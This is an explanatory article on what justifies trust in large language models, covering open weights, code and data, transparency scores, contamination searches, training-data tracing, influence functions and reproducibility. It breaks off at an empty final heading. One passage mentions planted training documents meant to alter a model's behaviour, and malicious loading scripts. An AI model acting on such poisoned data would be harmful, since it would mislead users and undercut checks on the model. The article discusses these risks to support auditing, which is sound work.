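# Trust in large language models: disclosure of code and data, and the ability to predict behaviour

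## What it means to trust a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. People use such models to look up medical advice, draft contracts and write software, often when they cannot easily check the answers themselves. People disagree about how far users should trust these answers, and on what grounds. Some researchers call for disclosure, meaning that developers should publish how they made the model, above all the training code and training data. Others object that even full publication leaves a model unexplained. They want predictive understanding, which is an account of the model, tested on new cases, that lets people predict how it will behave. A simpler view is that a good enough record of behaviour makes both unnecessary.

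### From code and data to weights

Much of the disagreement comes from how developers make these models. They write code that sets up a neural network and a procedure for adjusting it, but they don't write in rules of grammar or facts about medicine. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on strings of numbers that stand for words. Its output also depends on other numbers, called weights or parameters, of which a large model can have billions or even trillions. No one knows beforehand which values will work, so researchers start with random ones, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, and then adjust them through training.

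Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist and linguist at Brown University, gives a handy example in Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?*, a podcast from May 2025: a sentence about a school bus driving past "my house". The training procedure feeds the network everything up to "my", and the network returns a probability for each possible next word, say 0.20 for "house" and less for "car" or "yard". The procedure then looks up the word that really came next in the training text. A standard measure of the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that word, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. For every weight, the procedure works out how a slight change would affect the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

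new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

After one such step, the probability of "house" might rise from 0.20 to 0.21. After trillions of these steps, the developer has a file of numbers that can be used to generate fluent text. Most developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. This changes the same numbers again.

The code for a language model only describes how to fit patterns in data, and the patterns themselves end up in the weights. The people who wrote the code can therefore explain every line of it without being able to work out how the finished model will behave. Pavlick compares this to baking. Someone with a recipe knows the steps and roughly what happens when the baking soda is missing or banana replaces the eggs, but does not necessarily know the chemistry and cannot say precisely why the cake turned out as it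 did. She says researchers similarly understand parts of the process, but not well enough to give guarantees about a system or to predict its behaviour without running it.

A baker who has the recipe can tell a guest with an allergy whether the cake contains nuts, without knowing any chemistry. Similarly, someone with a model's code and data can answer some questions about it without understanding how training produces its behaviour.

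Reading the weights directly does not close the gap. Anyone who has them can print out every value, and can also record the activations, the numbers that the network computes inside itself while processing one input. It is a wealth of data that any neuroscientist would envy, as Quanta Magazine puts it, and yet the numbers do not add up to an explanation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what this internal activity represents and how it produces the output, have worked out how models do some simple tasks. They have also found models that use different procedures for variants of one task, and models in which other components take over when someone switches a component off. Nor can a user simply ask the model why it gave an answer. Training favours words that are likely to follow such a question, Pavlick points out, and nothing in it ties the reply to what happened inside. (Her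 group has found that explanations and behaviour agree more often than she expected, and is still trying to find out why.)

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished three reasons a system can be opaque: a company may keep it secret, the person looking at it may lack the technical training, or the learned system may be too complex for anyone to follow. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, adopts this division, and two of his cases illustrate the difference between secrecy and complexity. COMPAS is a commercial tool that several American courts and probation offices have used to predict whether offenders will reoffend. Defendants found its scores hard to dispute in part because the method was proprietary. Deep Patient is a neural network that researchers trained on 12 years of medical records from 700,000 patients. It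 predicted diseases such as diabetes, schizophrenia and cancer better than simpler algorithms did, but its makers could not explain how, even though they had all the code and data.

Publishing the code and data would have ended the secrecy around COMPAS. It helps people who lack expertise indirectly, by letting outside specialists examine the system for them. It would have changed little for Deep Patient, because the makers already had everything there was to publish. Von Eschenbach thinks that a network of this size may never become transparent to anyone, including experts. Interpretability researchers are in effect trying to prove that prediction wrong.

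### Trust, trustworthiness and contracts

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. People can trust someone who is not trustworthy. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very probably trusted her, and they would have stopped had they known. People can also fail to trust someone who is trustworthy, for instance when prejudice leads them to disbelieve a reliable witness.

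*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) gives the most useful definitions of trust in AI systems. It argues that all trust in AI is trust in a contract, which anyone discussing that trust should state explicitly. The contract might be that the system answers accurately, that it does not leak personal data, or that it treats people of different races alike. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if she believes it can and makes herself vulnerable to the result. Because trust requires risk, a user who already knows the answer is not trusting the model when it gives the same answer. The question "is this model trustworthy?" is incomplete unless it names a contract, since the same model may be good at summarising reports and bad at keeping secrets.

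A user may have reason to trust some of a model's answers even when its overall accuracy is low. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right half of the time, no better than a coin toss, so a loan officer has little reason to trust it. She then learns from an explanation that the model is right much more often about one group of applicants than about another. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but she can now tell when to rely on its answers. On Jacovi and Miller's analysis, she had lacked knowledge of the pattern that separates the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

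They call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in trustworthiness would change the trust. Suppose a user trusts a model because its interface looks expensive. Expensive interfaces and good models often occur together, since both come from large budgets, but her trust is unwarranted because it would continue if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone. Jacovi and Miller propose testing for warranted trust by measuring how much people trust a system, handicapping or improving it, and then measuring their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. A user can trust an excellent model for a bad reason and never come to harm. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly distinguishes appropriate trust, which need not have the right cause, from warranted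 trust.

This standard is demanding and applies to every party in the dispute. When a developer publishes its training data, many people who will never open the files may feel reassured. If a worthless data set would have reassured them just as much, publishing the data has produced unwarranted trust. An impressive diagram of a model's internal workings can do the same.

According to Jacovi and Miller, warranted trust can arise in two ways. It can come from the system's reasoning, as when a doctor supports her advice with respectable studies. This works only if the user understands the system's real reasoning and already has some idea of what good reasoning on the subject looks like, so a layperson may gain nothing from even a very simple and readable model. Trust can also come from results, as when a doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses. In that case the user is trusting the evaluation,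 which helps only to the extent that the tested cases resemble the ones the user will bring.

### Origin and functional capacity

Both sides of the argument appear in *Applications*, a one-page text that the computational linguist David Hays wrote in 1979 to introduce six conference papers: "Trust arises from knowledge of origin as well as from knowledge of functional capacity." Hays had asked students whether they trusted computers. They trusted their pocket calculators to add and multiply, but would not accept a computer as a friend. In *Establishing Trustworthiness*, Litschko and colleagues (2023) adopted his sentence as their working definition of trust for language models. They took "origin" to mean mainly where the training data came from, and "functional capacity" to mean what a model can do and which skills it uses.

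When Hays wrote of origin, his example was a neighbour, whose genetic and cultural history gives more assurance than even long experience of him would. This is presumably because we share much of that history and can judge the neighbour by ourselves. Someone reading a training set cannot judge a model that way. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, an essay reprinted from The Conversation, observes that people are largely predictable to one another because they have human experience in common, and that this does not carry over to AI. So knowledge of a model's origin may well be worth having, but Hays's example does not show that it is worth more than experience of the model.

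Litschko and colleagues give better arguments than this one for considering disclosure necessary. Without access to the training data, they argue, nobody can tell whether it included the test questions, or how well it represented the language and subject of a new task. They add that models accessed through a company's interface tend to change over time, which makes old test results doubtful. They therefore hold that open access to data must have priority, but they also suggest publishing a history of the model's inputs and outputs as a less demanding minimum.

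The argument for predictive understanding is that people trust something so that they can count on it, and even complete knowledge of a model does not serve that purpose unless it helps them anticipate the model's behaviour. The Scientific American essay makes this argument and concludes that today's AI does not meet this requirement, since nobody can look at trillions of parameters and explain a decision.

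Those who would trust a language model on its track record accept that it is opaque but deny that this matters so much. Philosophers call the general idea reliabilism. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) discusses a dispute between Baron, who holds that a sound inductive basis is enough for trusting unexplainable AI, and Fan, who replies that opacity disqualifies it. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. Mitchell makes the more modest claim that opacity by itself should not entirely prevent trust.

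There may also be no single answer. If trust always concerns a contract, the evidence it needs depends on the contract and the person. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her books needs information about the training data, and she can't get it from the model's good behaviour. A list of training documents is of little use to a nurse who wants to know whether the next dosage will be right, because she needs evidence of the model's ability to get dosages right.

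Some philosophers would object to speaking of trust in a language model at all. Koskinen argues that the trust science depends on can hold only between agents who take responsibility for what they do. AI applications are not such agents, so on this view scientists can only rely on them, and must do so blindly because the applications are opaque. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between people, but denies that opacity stops people from taking responsibility for what an AI system does. Peters also says Koskinen overlooks how much human and AI opacity have in common.

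### Does trust require transparency?

Von Eschenbach gives the most detailed argument that trust requires some insight into how and why the trusted party acts. He begins with a minimal condition: A trusts B to do something only if A has good reason to believe that B is competent at it. But this condition also holds for a barista, on whom customers merely rely. Trust makes people vulnerable, and they feel betrayed when it fails, so he adds that A must have good reason to believe that B will act on A's behalf, which includes respecting A's values. In his example, a broker knows that a client cares about the climate but earns her a good return from coal and oil. The client may rightly feel betrayed even though she made money. How and why the broker acts therefore matter as much as the result, and the client needs some insight into both before she can judge the broker trustworthy. Von Eschenbach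 concludes that deep neural networks may be reliable, but that trust in them is not fitting because they do not offer this insight.

The argument depends on the assumption that the client needs insight into how the broker works to have good reason to believe that the broker respects her values. But she could check her statements for coal shares without knowing anything about the broker's thinking. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, "no fossil fuels" is a second contract, which she can check from outside like the first. A good part of what von Eschenbach counts as "how" can be turned into contracts about behaviour in this way.

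If the broker has avoided coal only because it was losing money, her statements will look exactly like those of a convinced environmentalist until the price of coal goes up. Until then, only knowledge of her reasons would tell the two apart. Von Eschenbach's step seems right in cases like this, where circumstances may change in a way the record does not cover, but it is much weaker where the future will closely resemble the past.

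His wider claim that accuracy is not enough has good support elsewhere. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly picked out criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. A judge who sentenced someone on that basis would violate due process, however accurate the network was. To object, though, one only needs to know that the input is a photograph of a face, and not how the network works internally.

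Von Eschenbach concedes that full knowledge of a network's inner workings would not create trust, any more than full knowledge of a friend's brain would. He wants reasons for the particular decision, like those a doctor gives a patient without teaching her the biology. His argument therefore lends little support to publishing code and data as such. He also allows that trust can pass through other people. A patient trusts her physician, who trusts a technician, who can presumably interpret the system. The system then has to be transparent to someone in the chain, but not to everyone who trusts it.

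This also shifts the burden onto whatever the technician uses to interpret the system. Often it is a second, simpler model that approximates the first, and Durán and Pozzi ask why anyone should believe the second one. Either a third model is needed to justify believing it, and so on until a human being can survey the last in the series, or somebody accepts an explanation on faith. If the technician accepts the explanation because it has worked before, she is again relying on a track record. To do better, she needs something she can examine herself, and with a commercial model the developer usually decides how much of that she gets.

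## What open code and data let outsiders check

A developer can publish a model's weights, its training data, the code that produced the weights from the data, or any combination of these. Each allows different checks. Outsiders who download the weights can run the model as often as they like and examine its internal workings, but they need the data to find out whether it was trained on a particular exam paper or novel.

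### Levels of openness

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) defines open data and an "open pipeline" fairly strictly. Open data means all or most of the text from every stage of training, including fine-tuning examples and any text that another model wrote. An open pipeline covers the code for filtering the data, training the model and testing it, along with documentation. The table below combines the paper's examples with those that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave in a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026).

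| What the developer publishes | Examples |
|---|---|
| None of the three; people use the model through the developer's own service | GPT, Claude, Gemini |
| Weights (open-weight models) | Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM |
| Weights and much of the data | Nvidia's Nemotron |
| Weights, code and all or nearly all of the data (fully open models) | Olmo, Pythia, Apertus, SmolLM, Marin |

Olmo, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, appears often in this field because outsiders can access nearly every part of it. The 2025 version, announced in Ai2's *Olmo 3*, includes models with 7 and 32 billion weights, along with the data sets, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intermediate stages of training.

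The boundaries between these levels are not always clear in practice. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the text, and the pages can change or disappear, as happened to a collection of books in the RedPajama data set. Zingg and colleagues still count such a list as open data if people can rebuild most of the collection from it. A fully open model may also have been trained on text from a closed model, whose own training data outsiders cannot see. The licences for DeepSeek and Kimi K3 set terms for using the models but give no access to the training data. DeepSeek's lets anyone use the weights for almost any purpose, while Lambert notes that companies selling access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million.

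Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run the European Open Source AI Index, treat openness as a matter of degree and rate each model on 15 features. They complain that Meta markets Llama as open source although the company has opened very little except the weights, which they call "the most inscrutable component".

### The dispute over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wants AI systems classed as either open source or not, rather than graded by how open they are. Its definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, requires developers to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. For the data, it requires only "data information", a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must explain where all the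 data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where to get every part that is public or for sale. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* add that developers must share any data that people may freely copy and pass on, but may withhold data they cannot legally share, such as patient records.

Volunteers tried out the definition on existing models. Pythia, Olmo and Google's T5 were among those that passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral were among those that failed.

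The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defends this compromise mainly on legal grounds. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records but not to let it publish them. The OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) adds that European copyright law lets developers train on protected works but not redistribute them. The OSI expects that requiring open-source AI to publish all its data would shrink it to a tiny niche, with nothing to offer in fields like medicine. It also argues that training data is not equivalent to source code, because programmers change a program by editing its source, while people who adapt a trained model usually start from the weights and don't need the original data.

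Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objects that the public cannot reproduce a system whose training data stays secret. He says the OSI compromised on this point because it saw no use in a definition that no existing system could meet, and that it should have published recommendations instead. He is less sure what the right standard would be and expects it to take at least a decade to work out. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) welcomes a clear statement of what does not count as open source but calls the data requirements contentious. About a year later, the news site FOSS Force (2025) went back to two of the first critics and found that neither had changed their mind. One of them, Bruce Perens, had written the original definition for software.

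Most of this dispute is about what people should be free to do with a model, but the difference between data and data information has practical consequences for anyone who wants to check one. A good description might show that a medical model learned from the records of three hospitals in wealthy cities, which would help a rural clinic decide whether to use it. But even a good description can't tell a researcher whether the training data included a particular test question. The same limit applies to the summaries of training data that some laws now require. The OSI accepts that training data is important for studying a model, and denies only that people need it to modify one. A model can therefore meet the 2024 definition even if outsiders can't run the searches described in the rest of this section on part of its data.

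### How much developers disclose

The best-known attempt to measure disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. For the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators (*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies prepared reports on themselves, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

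The mean score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The fall from 58 is partly due to a harder test. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. The list of companies also changed. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy its training took, but in 2025 it did not. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies willing to prepare their own reports also fell, from 74% to 30%.

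A company's total score is a poor guide to whether outsiders can check its data, since only 20 of the indicators concern data at all. AI21 Labs came third overall, with 66 points, without earning any of the five for basic properties of the data: its size, its languages, its subjects, whether any third party has access to it, and whether the description would allow someone to replicate it. The average company earned 15% of these points, and eight companies earned none. Only IBM released code that lets other people train and run its model. The five companies that publish their weights scored higher on average than the other eight, but publishing weights is no guarantee of openness about the rest: DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. (The index leaves out non-profits, so Ai2 has no score.)

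Legal risk gives developers a reason not to publish their training data. Anyone can search a public data set for copyrighted books or personal details and use what they find in a lawsuit, whereas it is much harder to prove what a closed data set contains. Zingg and colleagues say this legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of open training data. Still, IBM faces the same laws and earned every point for data. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies have more choice about disclosure than the threat of lawsuits suggests. IBM may be more open partly because it sells mainly to businesses, which tend to ask their suppliers more questions than chatbot users do.

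Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it looked at came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asks for. That requirement is in the OSI's 2024 definition of open-source AI, but the ten criteria Mozilla prints under this finding come from the OSI's older definition for software, which doesn't include it. Fully open models exist, and the report's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing weights, data and training code, but they are not the models that most people use. Mozilla also found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights. The OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report had an OSI-approved licence,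 but that this doesn't mean they meet the OSI's definition of open-source AI.

So the checks below are possible for only a few models, most of them from universities, non-profits and public projects.

### Finding test questions in the training data

Modern training sets are too large for anyone to read in full. The one for the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 2 contains 4.6 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), which would take a person more than 25,000 years to read without sleep. Outsiders have to search the data instead, so they need some idea of what to look for. Test questions are a good place to start because researchers know their exact wording.

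Developers advertise models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. If some of the questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and its score will be a weaker measure of how it handles new questions. A program can search the training text for each question, or for a long run of words from it.

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, for a score of 80%. The search finds 30 of the questions in the training data, and the model got all 30 right. That leaves 170 questions it had not seen, of which it answered 130 correctly:

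(160 − 30) / (200 − 30) = 130 / 170 ≈ 76.5%

A rival model with a score of 78% and no leaked questions would have looked worse before the search, and looks better after it.

The corrected score of 76.5% is fairer, but not perfect. At that rate, the model would probably have answered about 23 of the 30 leaked questions correctly anyway, so the leak was worth about seven extra answers. This estimate assumes that the leaked questions were about as difficult as the others. If they were easier, perhaps because easy questions get copied onto more websites, the remaining test is harder than the original and 76.5% is too low. Chance also affects scores more on the smaller test. With 170 questions, it can easily move a score by six points in either direction, so the rival's new lead of one and a half points is weak evidence that it is the better model.

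A search for identical words will also miss a question that someone reworded or translated before posting it online. The search can prove that a question leaked, but not that the test was clean. Published code helps a little, because it shows whether and how the developer tried to remove test questions before training.

When the training data is closed, outsiders depend on the developer to check it for overlap with the tests and report the result. In the 2025 index, none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed this overlap, although 12 of them published test results.

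A novelist can use the same kind of search to find out whether a model was trained on her books. If the published data is complete and is what the model was actually trained on, searching it for a few distinctive sentences from each book should be enough.

### Tracing an answer to matching text

A user may want to know where something a model has just written came from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces the Olmo models' answers to their training data while the user waits. It highlights passages in the answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

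The difficulty is speed. An answer of a few hundred tokens contains many thousands of possible passages, and a program that read through trillions of tokens for each would never finish. OLMoTrace relies on an index called a suffix array. Imagine a list of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All the places where "built for the 1962" occurs will then be next to one another in the list. To find them, the computer looks at the middle of the list, sees whether the phrase should come earlier or later, throws away the wrong half and repeats. For a list of 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps. (Olmo's list is in several parts, which the computer searches at the same time.)

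The same search also finds partial matches. The computer looks up all the text from some starting point to the end of the answer. The list will almost never contain all of that text, but the search finds the place where it would have been. One of the two entries next to that place must share the longest opening with it of any entry in the list. A single lookup for each starting point therefore finds the longest passage beginning there that also occurs in the training data.

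Most of these passages are commonplace, like "one of the most important". The program first drops any that lie inside a longer match or run past the end of a sentence. It then multiplies together the frequencies of each remaining passage's tokens and keeps the passages with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain unusual words. For a 458-token answer, it keeps 23 passages. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage and ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the whole conversation.

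In a test on 98 conversations, where answers averaged 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds per answer. It ran on a single rented server without the specialised chips that language models need, but the index occupied up to 40 terabytes of disk space.

Liu and colleagues show what a user can do with the results. When Olmo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found the phrase in the training data and led to the web page it came from, so the user could judge the source. A line in a Tolkien-style story Olmo wrote matched a piece of fan fiction. When Olmo correctly solved a problem from a mathematics competition, one step of the calculation appeared word for word in its training data.

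Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the model's output or that it supports what the output says. Olmo may have memorised the line of calculation, for example, or it may have learned how to count combinations from thousands of other exercises and worked out the same line. The match would look the same in both cases. The Space Needle's date must also be in a great many documents that word it differently, and the model may have learned it more from these than from the ones on the screen. A match also does not make a statement true, since the tool will find a popular falsehood in the training data just as easily as a fact.

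Failing to find a match is not conclusive either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables, a change a programmer might make to hide copying. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving only short matching pieces that appear in many files, so the true source no longer ranks first. OLMoTrace did better than the paper's preferred method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Some documents also affect a model's behaviour on subjects they never mention, and no search for matching words could reveal that influence.

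For some contracts, a match between a model's output and a training document is enough evidence. If a model should not repeat private addresses or long passages from copyrighted books, an output identical to a training document is a violation, or close to one, whatever mechanism produced it. If someone wants to know why the model produced the output, a match can suggest an explanation but does not establish the cause.

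### Estimating which documents mattered

A more direct question about cause is how the answer would have changed if a certain document had not been in the training data. Influence functions estimate this without training the model again. Statisticians developed the idea, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. The usual formula is:

influence of z on q = − g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training document, and q is the answer under study together with its question. g(z) lists the slopes of the error on z, one for each weight, which the training procedure also uses. g(q) is the corresponding list for the answer. H is a table of curvatures that records how each slope, averaged over all the training data, changes as each weight changes, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

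The second part of the formula, −H⁻¹ g(z), estimates how the finished weights would shift if training had put slightly more emphasis on the document z. Multiplying by g(q) turns that shift into a change in the error on the answer. If the result is negative, more emphasis on z would have lowered the error, so the document made this answer more likely. Multiplying the result by −1/n estimates the effect of leaving z out of a set of n documents.

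For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which is trained to be as close as possible to ten numbers that average 5. If the error on each number is half the squared distance, training will settle on a weight of 5. One of the ten numbers is 14, and we want to estimate what the weight would have been without it. The slope of the error for that number is 5 − 14 = −9 and the curvature is 1, so leaving out this one number of the ten should shift the weight by −9/10, to 4.1. Training on the other nine numbers, which add up to 36, gives a weight of 4. The estimate is slightly off, but it doesn't require retraining.

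Influence functions take far more computation for a language model. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 2, H has 32 billion rows and 32 billion columns, or about 10²¹ entries, and each of the 3.2 billion training documents needs its own list of slopes. Liu and colleagues judged in 2025 that influence functions work well on a small scale but need too much computation for trillions of tokens of training data, so they settled for matching text. Researchers who use influence functions on larger models replace H with a rough approximation and calculate the influence of only a shortlist of documents. If they choose the shortlist by looking for similar words, they can miss the same documents that OLMoTrace misses.

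The formula also has limitations that call for caution about the results. It assumes that training has run until no small change in the weights would reduce the error further, but developers usually stop training large models well before that. It also assumes that H has an inverse, which it generally doesn't when many different combinations of weights work equally well. Researchers therefore have to adjust H before they can use it, and the ranking of documents can depend on how they adjust it. Finally, the formula estimates the effect of a tiny change in emphasis on one document. If 200 websites repeat the same false claim, removing any one of them will hardly change the model, so each may get an influence near zero even though together they are entirely responsible for the error.

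An influence score is thus a prediction about an experiment that nobody has run. It's useful for deciding which experiment to run first.

### Retraining with different data

To test whether suspect documents affect a model's behaviour, researchers train one model on the original data and another on the same data without those documents. They keep everything else the same and compare how the two models behave. Any consistent difference must come from the documents.

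"Consistent" matters here because large-scale training involves some randomness. As Zingg and colleagues explain, training twice with the same code and data will not produce the same weights, so a single pair of models may differ by chance. Suppose a model often gives the wrong dose for a drug, and researchers suspect a particular website. They train three models with the website and find 30, 34 and 32 wrong answers per 100 questions. Three models trained without it give 9, 13 and 11. Results within each group differ by at most 4, while the group averages differ by 21, so the website very likely causes about two thirds of the errors, and the other 11 have some other cause. None of the methods that need less computation could have shown this. Retraining also works for the 200 websites that repeat each other, because researchers can remove them all at once.

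The experiment requires the data, the code and a lot of money. IBM's Granite 3 model is small by current standards, with 8 billion weights, but IBM reported to the transparency index that it spent about $10 million on the model, including $2 million for the final run of the main training stage. Answering one question about one website would take six such runs, at a cost of $12 million. Even a partial run is expensive. Ai2 used 224 processors for another 21 days to extend just the last stage of training for one Olmo 3 model.

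Researchers have two main ways of reducing the cost. One is to start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. If the developer saved one at the halfway point, researchers can continue from there with different data and pay for only the second half. But the model may still retain whatever it learned from the suspect documents in the first half.

The other way is to work with small models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, for this kind of research in 2023, and it has been a standard choice since. But language models have changed a great deal since then. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released a successor of sorts called Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights that share one design and one training recipe. It includes code, logs and checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers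 can start from any checkpoint and try a different approach.

The five sizes are useful because a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. If removing a set of documents has about the same effect on all five Olmicro models, researchers can reasonably expect a similar effect at 7 billion weights. If the effect shrinks or grows with size, they can see the trend. Extending that trend to a commercial model perhaps a thousand times larger, with different data and a different design, is much closer to guesswork.

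If only a model's weights are public, outsiders can fine-tune it on additional documents and see what changes, but they cannot remove documents from the original training data and retrain it. They can therefore show that a certain kind of text would make the model worse, but not whether such text caused its current behaviour.

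## Checking that a model is what its developer says it is

All the checks in the previous section assume that the published code and data produced the model. This assumption matters more when a search finds nothing than when it finds something. If someone finds a benchmark question in the published data, the finding needs little further proof, because a developer is unlikely to plant evidence against itself. But if a novelist searches the data for her books and finds nothing, the developer may have left out the files that contained them, and she has to take its word that there was no other data.

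### The comparison with open-source software

Users of open-source software are in a better position. Programmers write it as source code, which a program called a compiler turns into the file that people run. Where the developer supports "reproducible builds", anyone can repeat this step and compare the result, bit by bit, with the file they downloaded, so someone is likely to notice if the developer has added anything extra. Zingg and colleagues argue, for four reasons, that the comparison with open-source software fails for language models, although advocates of open models often claim similar advantages for them.

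Even if a developer discloses everything used to build a model, outsiders may be unable to confirm that the disclosure is accurate. They would have to train the model again, which few can afford, and they would get different weights even if the developer had been completely honest. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) adds that rebuilding a model faithfully depends on using the exact version of every piece of software involved, down to the compiler.

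Models are also difficult to patch. A programmer can usually fix a security hole in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users. But nobody knows which of a model's billions of weights to change. Developers can fine-tune the model to suppress a bad behaviour, but this is unreliable and sometimes only makes the flaw harder to find. To be sure of removing it, they would have to retrain the model from scratch. Even then, there is no established way to get the new version to people who downloaded the old one, many of whom have modified their copies.

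Flaws in a language model can also endanger people who have never used it, whereas a security flaw in ordinary software mostly endangers the people who run it, so they have a reason to install the fix. If someone can get a model to help make a weapon, that person has no reason to switch to a safer version, and the potential victims may be no safer even if every well-meaning user updates.

Finally, models are hard to interpret. People can read source code, but they can't read weights, and nobody can inspect trillions of tokens closely enough to notice a few documents that someone planted to change the model's behaviour. If an outsider does find one, she can't easily tell whether the developer put it there or unknowingly collected it from a website. (This difficulty also hampers dishonest developers, who can't be sure in advance what their planted documents will do.)

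Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of a fully open model still have to place a lot of trust in its developer. Limited reproducibility and low interpretability support this conclusion. The problems with patching and with harm to strangers support a separate claim, that openness may not make anyone safer, because finding a flaw helps defenders only if they can fix it.

The comparison somewhat idealises software. As the paper acknowledges, serious bugs have survived for years in open code, and one empirical study found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of security holes. Still, users who distrust a software developer have a way to check the build, which they usually don't have for a model.

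Some people argue that publication keeps developers honest even if the chance of getting caught is small. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this works when detection is so weak, but the argument has some merit, because copies of a public data set will survive and a developer can't know what tools people will have for searching them in five years. The deterrent is much weaker against a developer who can blame a planted document on whoever wrote the website.

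Someone who downloads a model's weights can test the model and then run the same file, so nobody can replace it with a worse one in between. Users can confirm that they have the developer's original, and not an altered copy from another website, by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. If the developer also publishes the code for preparing data and training the model, reviewers can check it like any other software. Such review is useful because researchers have found models on popular platforms that came with malicious loading scripts. Outsiders can also repeat short stretches of training to see whether their results roughly match the developer's.

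### Why the same recipe gives different weights

"About right" is the best that outsiders can normally hope for, because of the way computers add. They store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. In single precision, a common format, the numbers available around 100,000,000 are eight apart. The computer can't store 99,999,999, so it rounds it to 100,000,000. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions:

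(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

Every training step adds up long lists of numbers. The chips do this quickly by dividing each list among thousands of small processors and combining the partial sums. Different chips divide the work differently, and delays in fetching data can also change the order of addition. The resulting errors are usually tiny, but they build up because each step starts from the weights the last one produced.

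In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured how much a model's weights can differ when its training is repeated. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, twice with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The two sets of final weights were about 95% as far apart as those of models trained with different starting weights and a different data order, so one could hardly have told from the weights alone that the two runs were related.

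Most training software has a deterministic mode that reduces this variation. It brought the distance down to about 57% for ResNet-20 but did not help with the larger ResNet-50. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) explain that such a mode is only meant to make a calculation repeatable on the same machine. An auditor with another type of chip can still get a different answer.

Two models that differ because of rounding may be equally accurate overall but still give very different answers in individual cases, as Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) note in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. Rounding will make even an honest developer's model fail a bit-by-bit comparison, which gives a dishonest developer an excuse for a mismatch. A failed comparison therefore does not show whether the developer is honest.

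### Proving how a model was trained

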